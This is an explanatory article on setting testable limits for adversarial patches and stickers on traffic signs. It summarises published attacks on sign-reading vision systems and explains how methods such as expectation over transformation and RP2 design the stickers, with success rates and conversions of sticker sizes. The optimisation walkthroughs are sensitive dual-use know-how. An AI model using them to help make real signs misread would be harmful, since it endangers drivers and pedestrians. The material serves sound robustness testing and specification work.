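# Setting limits on adversarial patches and stickers on traffic signs

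## What a sticker attack on a traffic sign is, and what about it can be limited

In a sticker attack on a traffic sign, someone puts a printed pattern on the sign to make a vehicle's camera system misread or miss it. People can often still read the sign. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, at first against their own image-recognition programs and later against commercially available cars.

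Camera systems that read traffic signs are now common in cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports, from company websites and manuals, that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States have such a system. Some systems only show the driver a symbol on the dashboard, while others let the car react to the sign. Anyone who wants to test a system against stickers, or require it to withstand them, has to specify which stickers count.

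### How a camera system reads a sign

The software has to find and identify any sign in each camera frame, and settle on one answer over the whole approach to the sign. Deep neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of labelled pictures, now do most of this work.

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. In a two-stage system, a detector locates the signs in the frame, the software crops the picture to each one, and a classifier assigns each crop to a type such as "stop" or "speed limit 25". A one-stage system outputs positions and types together, which takes less computing but tends to be less accurate. YOLO is the best-known family of one-stage detectors, and Faster R-CNN is the usual two-stage example. Early work often attacked only one of the two stages. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), for example, the detector is a conventional routine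 that searches the frame for circular edges, and only the classifier is a neural network.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) attacks a version of the YOLO detector. For each candidate box in the frame, this detector outputs the probability that the box holds any object, a correction to the box's position, and a probability for each type of object. If a sticker lowers the first probability far enough, the detector no longer reports the sign. If the sticker shifts the type probabilities instead, the detector still reports the sign but labels it as the wrong type.

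Cars also carry detections over from one frame to the next, and commercial systems do so for longer than researchers had assumed. Wang and colleagues parked four recent car models in front of a sign, showed it for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still acted on the sign after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, so these cars seem to store the sign with its location and clear it only when they pass that location.

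### What a sticker can cause

Jia and colleagues separate four goals that an attacker may have:

- a chosen wrong reading (a "targeted" attack), such as a stop sign that the system reports as a speed limit;
- any wrong reading (an "untargeted" attack);
- a missed sign (a "hiding" attack);
- a sign reported where none stands (an "appearing" attack).

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known targeted attack, meaning one that aims for a particular wrong reading. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". Causing a particular wrong reading is harder than causing any wrong reading, since every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. A system that resists only targeted attacks has therefore passed the weaker test. For a stop sign, it makes sense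 to count misses and wrong readings together, because the car may fail to stop either way. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of more than 14,000 photographed signs, does this. It counts an attack as successful if the detector found the clean sign but, with the patch on, either misses it or gets its type wrong.

A false sign can hang on a wall or a lamp post, where there is no real sign face on which to limit the sticker's size or position. The limits described below are for stickers on real signs, so they apply mainly to the other three goals.

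Commercial systems remember a detected sign for a long time, which makes hiding attacks harder than appearing attacks. To hide a stop sign, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could have detected the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. A false sign only has to be detected once. Suppose there are ten such moments and that they are independent, which is not quite true because neighbouring frames look alike. A sticker that hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each moment hides it for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A false sign that is detected with a probability of only 0.1 at each moment has about a 65% chance of being detected at least once. Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks to account for this memory, and some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. A requirement therefore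 has to specify whether its success rate is per frame or per approach.

### The patch and the attacker

The printed pattern used in a sticker attack is usually called an adversarial patch. It covers a bounded region and is designed to make a vision model err. Once it is on the sign, it is called a "sticker". *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name. Most earlier attacks altered every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. That works on a computer file but poorly on a street, where an attacker cannot repaint the background and a camera may not register faint changes. Brown and colleagues instead replaced one part of the image completely, without trying to hide the change. Their test classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With their sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99%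 confidence.

That sticker was universal, meaning one pattern had to work in any scene. At the other extreme, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, computed a new patch for each image and each position in it. For road signs, the useful middle case is one pattern per sign class, which an attacker could print once and put on any stop sign. Hingun and colleagues compared this with one pattern per individual sign, using a 10-inch square patch on detectors already trained on correctly labeled patched signs. Against Faster R-CNN, the class-wide pattern succeeded on 5.1% of signs and the individual patterns on 16.0%. Against DINO, a newer detector, the figures were 0.1% and 2.7%. The individual patterns are the more severe test, though the class-wide pattern is arguably closer to what a vandal would have.

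Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the values the network learned. Without access to the target, an attacker can still design a sticker on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target.

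Researchers disagree about whether a real attacker on cars would have white-box access. Eykholt and colleagues assume so, because someone could reconstruct a close copy of a vehicle's model. Wang and colleagues reply in effect that no general method of doing this works on commercial sign readers, and they test only attacks transferred from substitute models. They reproduced three published hiding attacks and tried them in 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car. Two combinations worked, both on the stop sign and the same car, and they worked in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

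The 6.67% figure covers only stickers designed on two other models, so it doesn't measure how often these cars can fail. A manufacturer testing its own product already has white-box access, and NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test the worst case.

### Why the stickers need limits

If a sticker's size is not limited, it can replace the sign entirely. If someone covered the whole face of a stop sign with a printed speed limit, a system that reported a speed limit would be correctly reading what is in front of it, and it would not be sensible to require the answer "stop".

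Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the same observation to argue that much research on small changes to images defends against an attack that nobody has a reason to choose. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. All of these are easier than computing a subtle pattern, and they work on any model. Signs also blow down or go missing without any attacker, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign anyway.

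The objection is a good reason not to treat resistance to stickers as the safety of the whole intersection, but it has less force against testing for stickers. A bagged or fallen sign fails for human drivers too, and someone is likely to report it. McCoyd and colleagues point out that stickers on road signs are common, people read the signs regardless, and nobody hurries to remove the stickers, so an adversarial one could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues themselves ask researchers to state what an attacker may do, and they want rules under which neither side wins automatically. In one of their categories, which fits this case well, the attacker starts from an object he did not choose and may change it in any way that preserves its content. For a traffic sign, that means people can still read it. Legibility is hard to measure during a test, though, so testers need limits they can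 check with a ruler, a template or a colour instrument.

### Five limits, and two things to state beside them

A 30-inch (76 cm) US stop sign is a convenient example. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the federal manual for road signs, sets the minimum size at 30 inches on single-lane conventional roads and 36 inches on multi-lane roads and expressways, with 48 inches for the oversized version. A regular octagon 30 inches across has an area of 2(√2 − 1) × 30², or about 746 square inches (0.48 m²). A square sticker covering one tenth of that area would measure about 8.6 inches (22 cm) on each side.

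Five properties of a sticker can be limited in this way. The values in the table are only examples of the form a limit can take.

| Limit | What it fixes | Example for the 30-inch stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Total sticker area as a share of the sign face | At most 10% |
| Placement mask | Where on the sign a pattern may go | On the red field, not on the letters |
| Number and shape | How many separate stickers, and with what outlines | At most two, both rectangular |
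| Colours | Which colours the pattern may contain | Black and white |
| Finest detail | The smallest feature in the pattern | Nothing narrower than half an inch (13 mm) |

The admissible set is all the stickers that satisfy the stated limits. Any property not mentioned in those limits is unrestricted. McCoyd and colleagues, for instance, allow their attacker a square of limited size, anywhere in the image, with any pixel values. This limits area, number and shape, but not placement, colours or detail.

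Several of the limits come from having to make a physical sticker, as Eykholt and colleagues explained when they designed theirs. The attacker can alter the sign but not the scenery behind it, so the pattern has to stay on the sign's face. A printer can reproduce only some colours, and it reproduces those imperfectly. The camera has to be able to resolve the pattern, so very fine or faint detail is wasted.

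A statement of the limit should also give the size of the sign. Hingun and colleagues measure their patches in inches and assume the expressway size for each sign, which is 36 inches for a stop sign. Their smallest patch, 10 inches square, covers about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign but 13% of a 30-inch one. A 10% limit would therefore allow this patch on the larger sign but not on the smaller one.

Viewing conditions (distance, angle, light, weather and the speed of the car) are part of the test rather than the sticker, but they can affect the result as much as a change in the sticker does. When Hingun and colleagues left out the step that matches a patch's brightness to the light in the photograph, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on one detector and 14 on another. Published tests also vary widely in the conditions they cover. Jia and colleagues filmed from distances of up to 30 metres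 and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side, in sun, under cloud and at night. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

The attacker's knowledge has to be stated alongside the limits for the same reason. It doesn't change which stickers are admissible, but it does affect how likely a search is to find the worst one. The term "black-box" is too loose here because it covers both an attacker who can query the system thousands of times and one who never queries it.

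### Hard limits, penalties and test conditions

A rule that a sticker may cover at most 10% of the sign's face is a hard limit. Every sticker either meets it or doesn't, and two testers using the same ruler should agree on which. A preference for smaller stickers is a penalty, which discourages large stickers without excluding any.

The hard limit on area and the penalty for area can produce different results when a computer searches for the most harmful sticker. In an invented example, one sticker covers 8% of the sign's face and fools the system in 60% of frames, while another covers 25% and fools it in 90%. The hard limit allows only the smaller one. The penalty method scores each sticker as the share of frames fooled minus a weight times the area. With a weight of 1, the small sticker scores 0.52 and the large one 0.65, so the search returns the large one. With a weight of 3, the scores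 are 0.36 and 0.15, so it returns the small one. The weight is a setting inside the attacker's program, so nobody can check it by looking at a sign.

Published attacks mix hard limits and penalties, sometimes within one paper. Brown and colleagues describe a hard limit for disguising a patch: no pixel may differ from a chosen picture by more than a fixed amount. For the disguised patch in their experiment, they instead minimised the overall distance from a tie-dye pattern, which is a penalty, and cut the patch to the outline of a peace sign, which is a hard limit on shape. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the method behind the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, combines a hard limit on placement with penalties on the size of the change and on unprintable colours. Penalties are a sensible way to guide a search but a poor basis for a requirement, because they don't define which stickers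 the system must withstand. McCoyd and colleagues had to fix the maximum patch size in advance to prove, for many test images, that no patch would succeed.

Viewing conditions have to be limited in a third way, since no tester can try every distance and every light. The tester states a range, such as 5 to 30 metres in daylight, samples views from it, and reports the share in which the system misreads the sign. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues produced the chosen wrong reading in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Whether an error rate of 84.8%, or of 5%, counts as a failure depends on a threshold that someone has to set before the test.

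## How attack algorithms build the limits in: expectation over transformation and RP2

A program that designs a sticker has to sample viewing conditions, as a tester does, and search for a pattern that works across the sample. Attackers commonly do this with expectation over transformation (EOT), a 2017 method. RP2, also from 2017, samples photographs of a real sign. Its formula also has terms for where the pattern may go, how strong it may be and whether a printer can produce it.

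### The loss for one photograph

Take a single photograph x of a stop sign, stored as a list of pixel values, and a model f that outputs a probability for each type of sign. The attacker wants a change δ to the pixels that makes the model report some target y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". A loss J measures how far the model is from that answer. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, so a probability of 0.01 means a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.1. The attacker's problem is then:

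minimise J(f(x + δ), y*), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number for the size of the whole change, and ε is the upper limit on it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, start from this version. Eykholt and colleagues move the size of the change into the quantity that the program minimises:

minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

The first version has a hard limit, and the second has a penalty with weight λ. Both use gradient descent. The program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss (the gradient), adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This requires white-box access to the model.

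The result fits one grid of pixels. Once someone prints it and points a camera at it, the sign's size, angle and brightness in the frame change, so few pixel values match those the program worked with. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They computed patterns for photographs of stop signs, printed the altered signs on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they treat as equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away. Their "destruction rate" is the share of patterns that fooled the model as image files but no longer did so as prints. For one iterative attack on the YOLO detector, it was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres.

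Another result suggests that distance does not always protect the detector. The team also computed patterns against a separate sign classifier, and these were coarser. With the simplest of the three attack methods, YOLO's detection rate on these prints was 70% of its rate on clean prints at 0.5 metres, and only 23% at 1.5 metres. So each pattern worked best at a particular distance. YOLO found only 65% of the clean prints at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres, however, so it was performing poorly even without an attack. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and Athalye's team published a method for doing so in the same month.

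### Averaging the loss over many views

In EOT, a transformation t is a function that turns the attacker's image into the image that the model receives. It might rotate the image by 10 degrees, shrink it by a fifth and darken it slightly. The attacker chooses a distribution D of such transformations and minimises the expected loss, which is the average over all of them, weighted by how often D produces each one:

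minimise E[J(f(t(x + δ)), y*)], with t drawn from D

Athalye and colleagues treat the limit on size in the same way. They limit the average difference between the changed and unchanged images after the transformation, measured in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see.

Suppose there are only three views of a sign, from 5, 10 and 20 metres. With pattern A, the model gives the target a probability of 0.95 at 10 metres and 0.02 at the other two distances. With pattern B, the probability is 0.6 at all three. A search using only the 10-metre photograph returns A, because A has the lower loss there (0.05 against 0.51). EOT returns B, because it averages the loss over all three views, which gives 2.6 for A and 0.51 for B. The logarithm strengthens this effect, because a view where the target's probability is near zero adds a very large loss.

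Nobody can compute the average exactly when there are infinitely many views. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a random sample gives a usable estimate:

gradient of E[J] ≈ (1/n) × the sum over i = 1 to n of the gradient of J(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y*)

In each round, the program therefore does the following:

1. It draws n transformations at random from D.
2. It applies each one to the current pattern and runs the model on the result.
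3. It traces each loss back through the model and through the transformation to the pattern's own pixels.
4. It averages the n gradients, moves the pattern a small step and clips any pixel value that no image can have.

The third step needs a differentiable transformation. For flat images, rotation, scaling and brightness changes all qualify because they can be written as t(x) = Ax + b. The matrix A holds the contribution of each pixel in the pattern to each pixel in the camera's image, and multiplying by its transpose converts the gradient for the camera's image into the gradient for the pattern. This covers stickers on signs, since they are flat.

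The sample in each round can be small. For three-dimensional objects, where every new view has to be rendered, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per round and reused up to 80% of them from the round before. Testers do not have to write the averaging code themselves, because the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over random transformations. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) averages over a batch of different images as well as transformations, as would be needed to design a sticker for any stop sign.

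Averaging solved most of the problem that Lu's team had found. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target, and tested each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier assigned the target label in 96.4% of them. The test was about as favourable as possible, because the transformations came from the same distribution that the program had optimised over. The attack succeeded less often in photographs of real objects. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball as an espresso in 59.

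EOT's inventors point out that it gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. They also found that a wider distribution generally needs a larger change to the image. If the attacker is allowed only a very small change, or needs the pattern to work across too wide a range of views, a suitable pattern may not exist.

### The RP2 objective, term by term

RP2 puts everything into one formula:

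minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)], with xᵢ drawn from a set of views of the sign

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the classifier's input. The program multiplies the pattern δ by the mask pixel by pixel. Wherever the mask is zero, the product and its gradient are zero whatever the value of δ, so the program can't put a pattern there even if it would help the attack. The mask also caps the sticker's area and constrains its outline. For example, a mask made of two bars confines the pattern to those bars. These limits are coarse, because the classifiers that Eykholt's team attacked take images of only 32 by 32 pixels. If a 30-inch sign fills the image, each cell of the mask covers nearly an inch (2.4 cm) of the sign.

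The norm is only a penalty, and the attacker chooses its weight λ. Eykholt and colleagues raised λ to make a faint change to the arrow on a Right Turn sign, and the classifier still classified the sign as their target, a stop sign, in 11 of 15 test positions.

Even as a hard limit, the L2 norm would be awkward for a tester because it mixes a sticker's area with its contrast. It is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 100 pixels by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of 5, and so does changing 25 pixels by 1, although the first sticker is four times the size of the second.

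The second term is the non-printability score (NPS), which grows as the pattern's colours move away from a list of printable ones. It is also a penalty, so the program will accept an unprintable colour if that colour lowers the rest of the formula enough. Athalye and colleagues treated imperfect printing as a test condition instead of a restriction on the sticker. They had no list of allowed colours, but added random colour errors to the sampled transformations so that the pattern would still work if printed badly.

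The third term is the average loss, as in EOT, but the views come partly from photographs. The team photographed road signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then applied synthetic random crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions. They argue that purely synthetic transformations can miss physical effects. Athalye's team objects that taking and preparing so many photographs takes a lot of work, and that the method has no clear extension to three-dimensional objects. For traffic signs the objection is fairly weak, since a sign is flat and easy to photograph. But using photographs makes the range of conditions harder to state, because it depends partly on which photographs the attacker has, while a synthetic range can be written as numbers that anyone can reuse.

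Tᵢ is the alignment function, which transforms the pattern in the same way that the sign is transformed in photograph i. If the photograph was taken from 60 degrees to the side, the sign looks about half as wide, and Tᵢ narrows the pattern by the same factor. Without this step, the program would fit a differently shaped sticker to each photograph, and no single printed sticker would match them all.

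The mask is the only limit in the formula that a tester could check on a finished sticker, by holding a template against the sign.

### Searching for a place to put the stickers

Eykholt's team noticed that the mask's position affected how well an attack worked. They hypothesized that a sign has strong and weak regions for a given classifier, and they looked for the weak ones in two stages.

In the first stage, the mask covers the whole sign and the norm is L1, the sum of the absolute changes. L1 tends to concentrate a pattern in a few places. Reducing one pixel's change from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the sum as much as reducing another's from 0.92 to 0.91, so the program removes small changes wherever they do little for the attack. With squared changes, as in L2, the first reduction lowers the sum by 0.0003 and the second by 0.0183. Because removing small changes barely lowers this sum, they stay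 spread across the sign.

The attacker looks at a picture of the L1 solution and draws a mask over the regions where the pattern is concentrated. The mask can be shaped like graffiti or a few plain blocks. In the second stage, the program solves the problem again inside the mask, using L2 instead of L1.

A person chooses the mask partway through, and nothing guarantees that it is the best one. The weak regions are also specific to one classifier and one set of photographs. A successful sticker proves that the system has at least one weak spot, but a failed attempt reveals little about the rest of the sign. A requirement that allows stickers anywhere on the sign therefore needs a more thorough search.

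### What the stickers did to two small classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on two classifiers. LISA-CNN is a very small network, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained it on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a US dataset, and it classified 91% of the test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset in which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and its accuracy was 95.7%.

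For the stationary test, they photographed a real stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Five were at 5 feet (1.5 metres), from head-on to 60 degrees, and the farthest was at 40 feet (12 metres). All the photographs from beyond 20 feet were head-on. An image counted as a success only if the classifier classified the stickered sign as the chosen wrong sign and the clean sign correctly from the same position. One set of stickers imitated graffiti (the words "LOVE" and "HATE"), and the other consisted of abstract black and white blocks, which the team called camouflage art. The following counts regroup their results by distance.

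| Distance | Positions | Graffiti, LISA-CNN | Art, LISA-CNN | Art, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 feet | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 to 20 feet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 to 40 feet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 15 | 10 (66.67%) | 15 (100%) | 12 (80%) |

The 100% includes some narrow successes. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The 100% also comes from only 15 positions. Even if they had been a random sample, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%.

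For the drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, and drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a car would not process every frame and would take a majority vote. The 84.8% success rate mentioned earlier comes from this test, with the art stickers on LISA-CNN. The rate was 87.5% on GTSRB-CNN.

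Before this, however, a person had cropped each image by hand to match the clean images RP2 had worked from. When the team switched to a partly random crop that still contained at least most of the sign, the art stickers caused the targeted misreading an average of 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. They caused some kind of misreading 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Shifting the crop changed which wrong answer the classifiers gave more than it helped them find the right one.

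### From cropped signs to whole scenes

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), a second paper by Lu's team, mainly criticized the cropping. If someone crops a sign closely at 5 feet and again at 40 feet and resizes both crops to 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier receives two rather similar pictures. This removes most of the variation in distance and much of the variation in angle. A detector has to find the sign by itself and places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position and size within the box vary. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

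The claim about the crop is right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the crop's effect. The RP2 patterns were generated using classifiers, so the two detectors were also different models from the ones used to make the patterns, and stickers often work less well on a different model.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the RP2 team's follow-up, supports the argument about range. The team attacked YOLO v2 directly, and at first their patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to a different part of the image. They then placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of the optimisation. They also replaced the norm with total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, because the norm had produced pixelated patterns that stopped working at a distance. The new loss was the highest "stop sign" probability in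 any of the detector's 1,805 candidate boxes, so the attack had to suppress that probability in all of them.

YOLO v2 missed a stop sign with two rectangular stickers on it in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, in videos that began 30 feet (9 metres) away. Faster R-CNN, which the attack had not used, missed the sign in 58.9% and 18.9% of frames in the same videos. Lu's team had written that there was no evidence that such patterns existed for detectors. This attack provided some within a year, partly because the attacker had widened the range of views.

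A later replication shows how much one sticker's score can depend on the test. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, rebuilt the attack on YOLO v2. In the original outdoor set-up they measured 61.0% over the first 30 feet, close to the published 63.5%. Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, but a car passes a sign at the roadside, so they filmed again along the driving direction, from 45 metres away down to 4.

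| Distance | Clean sign detected | Sign with stickers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 71.2% for this sticker, which is the average share of misses over their nine distance bands (the last row of the table combines four). Weighting each band by its length lowers the rate to 61%. By the same unweighted average, the detector, YOLO v2, missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time. Most of the reported success comes from distances at which it detected no stop sign, with or without the sticker. In the two bands where it always detected the clean sign, the attack caused misses in 26% of frames if the bands count equally, or 15% if each counts by its length.

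They then fed the detection rates into a driving simulator. None of the attacks they tested, including this one, made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, because its tracking software always registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

### Why every limit depends on the viewing range

The graffiti stickers on LISA-CNN succeeded in 67% of positions overall, but in 20% at 5 feet and 100% from 15 feet outwards. If stickers count as harmful when they succeed in more than half of the positions tested, these are harmless when tested at 5 feet and harmful when tested at 15 to 40 feet. The stickers are the same in both tests, so no limit on size, placement or colour can separate the two cases.

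Narrowing the range can always produce this effect. A sticker's average score over a wide range is a weighted average of its scores over the parts, so unless it does equally well everywhere, it does better than its overall score in at least one part. A sticker that fails the attacker's threshold over 5 to 40 metres may therefore pass it over 10 to 15. If success means fooling the system in every view, any sticker that succeeds throughout a range also succeeds throughout each smaller range inside it, so narrowing the range can only add to the list of successful stickers.

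A test report should state both the range that the program optimised over and the range that the tester measured over. If the first is much narrower than the second, the sticker will be weak and the system will look better than it is. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested this with recent image classifiers. They designed each patch from a single view, fixed it in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real scene, and moved a virtual camera around it. Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect away from the original view. Weak EOT helped a little, strong EOT helped a great deal, and even stronger EOT brought no consistent further gain. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric transformations such as rotation, scale and perspective. Blur and camera noise alone did almost nothing.

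The same experiment varied the penalties. Raising the weight on printability from 0 to 0.5 barely changed where a patch worked. Changing the weight on the L2 norm also had little effect, and changing the weight on smoothness had a modest one. These comparisons used photographs of individual objects rather than road scenes, so the sizes of the effects may differ for signs. Still, the range of geometric transformations is the first setting a tester should check.

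Published ranges differ a good deal, though their units make this hard to see. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues varied the scale from 0.9 to 1.4 and the rotation by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. The patch attack in *Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a similar rotation, up to 20 degrees, but scales from 25% to 125%. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the first range of scales corresponds to driving from 14 metres to 9, and the second to driving from 25 metres to 5. RP2's test distances, from 40 feet to 5, vary by a factor of eight.

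How often an attack algorithm samples each view matters, as well as the range it samples from. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute the failures in their simulator partly to earlier attacks sampling sign sizes in proportions that don't match a real approach. If a car drives at a steady speed from 40 metres away to 5, half of its frames come from beyond 22.5 metres, where the sign appears at most about 22% as wide as it does at 5 metres. A program that samples widths uniformly between the smallest and the largest takes only 11% of its samples from that half of the drive. When the team corrected the sampling and also accounted for the car's braking, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. A system that withstands a sticker designed with unrealistic proportions of sign sizes may therefore still fail against one designed with realistic proportions.

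Synthetic views can also mislead the tester. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, and compared photographs with the common shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it into an image. The shortcut predicted that 60% of attacks would succeed at distances under 1 metre and angles over 45 degrees, but only 0.2% did in the photographs. Between 1 and 3 metres at the same angles, it predicted 56% and the photographs showed 67%, so the shortcut can overestimate or underestimate success. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) also found a gap when rotating a patch, with a stronger effect on digital images than on real ones.

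Some patterns still work outside the range they were designed for. The patches in *AngleRoCL* (2025) come from an image generator trained for many angles but one fixed distance, and they lost only 4.4 percentage points when the camera moved farther away. Lu's prints lost far more, so a tester can't assume that an arbitrary sticker will work outside its range.

A size limit such as 10% of the sign's face is therefore incomplete by itself. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, larger patches generally succeeded more often, but patches of every size lost their effect at unfavourable distances and steep angles. A claim that a system withstands every 10% sticker "from 5 to 30 metres" could rest on an average that includes distant frames, where no sticker works, and so hides a stretch of a few metres where one works nearly every time.

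## Measure and limit the size

Papers on patch attacks give the size of a patch as a share of the whole camera image, of a cropped picture of the sign, or of the sign's face, or as a length in inches. A "10% patch" can be the size of a sheet of office paper in one study and larger than the sign in another. Testers have to convert the sizes before they compare published results or copy a limit from one of them.

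### Converting sizes to a share of the sign's face

A stop sign W inches wide has an area of about 0.828W² square inches, and a rectangular sign's area is its width times its height. The table applies these formulas to sign sizes in FHWA's manual.

| Sign | Used on | Face area (sq in) | Share covered by a 10-inch square | Side of a square covering 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, 30 in | Single-lane roads | 746 | 13.4% | 8.6 in |
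| Stop, 36 in | Multi-lane roads, expressways | 1,074 | 9.3% | 10.4 in |
| Stop, 48 in | Oversized version | 1,909 | 5.2% | 13.8 in |
| Speed limit, 18 × 24 in | Slow, low-volume rural roads | 432 | 23.1% | 6.6 in |
| Speed limit, 24 × 30 in | Single-lane roads | 720 | 13.9% | 8.5 in |
| Speed limit, 48 × 60 in | Freeways | 2,880 | 3.5% | 17.0 in |

The face includes the letters and the border. According to the drawings in FHWA's *2024 SHS Release 3 Regulatory Warning TTC School Signs* (2024), the white border of a 30-inch stop sign is three quarters of an inch wide. The octagon inside it is 28.5 inches across, so the border takes up 1 − (28.5/30)², or 9.75%, of the face. A sticker that covered only the border would use up nearly all of a 10% limit.

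How size is measured matters for attacks that keep to the edge of the sign to avoid attention. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a ring-shaped patch and sets its width as a percentage of the image's dimensions. If an octagonal sign fills the image, a ring just inside its edge covers 15% of the face when the ring's width is only 4% of the sign's.

For a square crop of a stop sign, the conversion is:

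share of face = share of image × (image side ÷ sign width)² ÷ 0.828

Proofs of resistance often use a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on an image of 32 by 32, which covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, or 2.4% of the image. If a 30-inch stop sign exactly fills the image, each pixel is 0.94 inches wide, so the patch is 4.7 inches square and covers 2.9% of the sign's face. This share is larger because the corners of the image lie outside the octagon.

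Most crops also leave a margin around the sign. When Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier to sort signs by type, they left 10% padding on all four sides. If that means 10% of the sign's width, the image is 1.2 times as wide as the sign, and the same 5 by 5 pixels represent a patch 5.6 inches square, or 4.2% of the face. Margins differ between datasets, so a pixel size can't be converted to inches without looking up the margin. Resizing causes another error with signs that aren't square. On a 24 by 30 inch speed limit sign squeezed into 32 by 32 pixels, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels measures 3.8 by 4.7 inches.

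A sticker's share of the whole camera image is the least useful of these measures for a sign, because it changes as the car moves. Suppose a 36-inch stop sign appears 100 pixels wide in a frame of 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, the resolution of the REAP benchmark. A 10-inch square sticker on the sign covers about 0.025% of the frame, and about 0.1% at half the distance. The sticker covers 9.3% of the sign's face at both distances, and that share barely changes when the camera moves to one side, because the sign and the sticker narrow together.

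### When a pixel count is not a size

Some papers give a patch size that describes only the image file. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), a study of attacks on person detectors, every patch is 300 by 300 pixels, whatever its size on the person. Its size on the person is set separately, by making the side of the patch a constant c times the diagonal of the box around the person. Applied to a stop sign seen head-on, this rule would give a patch covering 2.41c² of the face, or 9.7% if c = 0.2.

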